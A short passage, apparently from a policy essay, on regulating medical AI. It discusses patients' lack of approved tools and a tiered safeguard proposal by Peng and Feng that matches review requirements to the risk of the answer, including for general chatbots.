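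Hospitals can limit switching by paying for approved tools and building them into their record systems. Patients have no one to do this for them, and a rule that keeps them from using safer products may leave them with only riskier ones. Peng and Feng would match the safeguards to the possible harm. A general definition would need little more than a source list, a date and a statement of uncertainty, while medication advice would need current guidance and either human review or a referral to a professional. This would keep simple answers quick and cheap. The approach would protect patients only if it also applied to general chatbots when they answer medical questions, and current device law mostly does not cover those chatbots.
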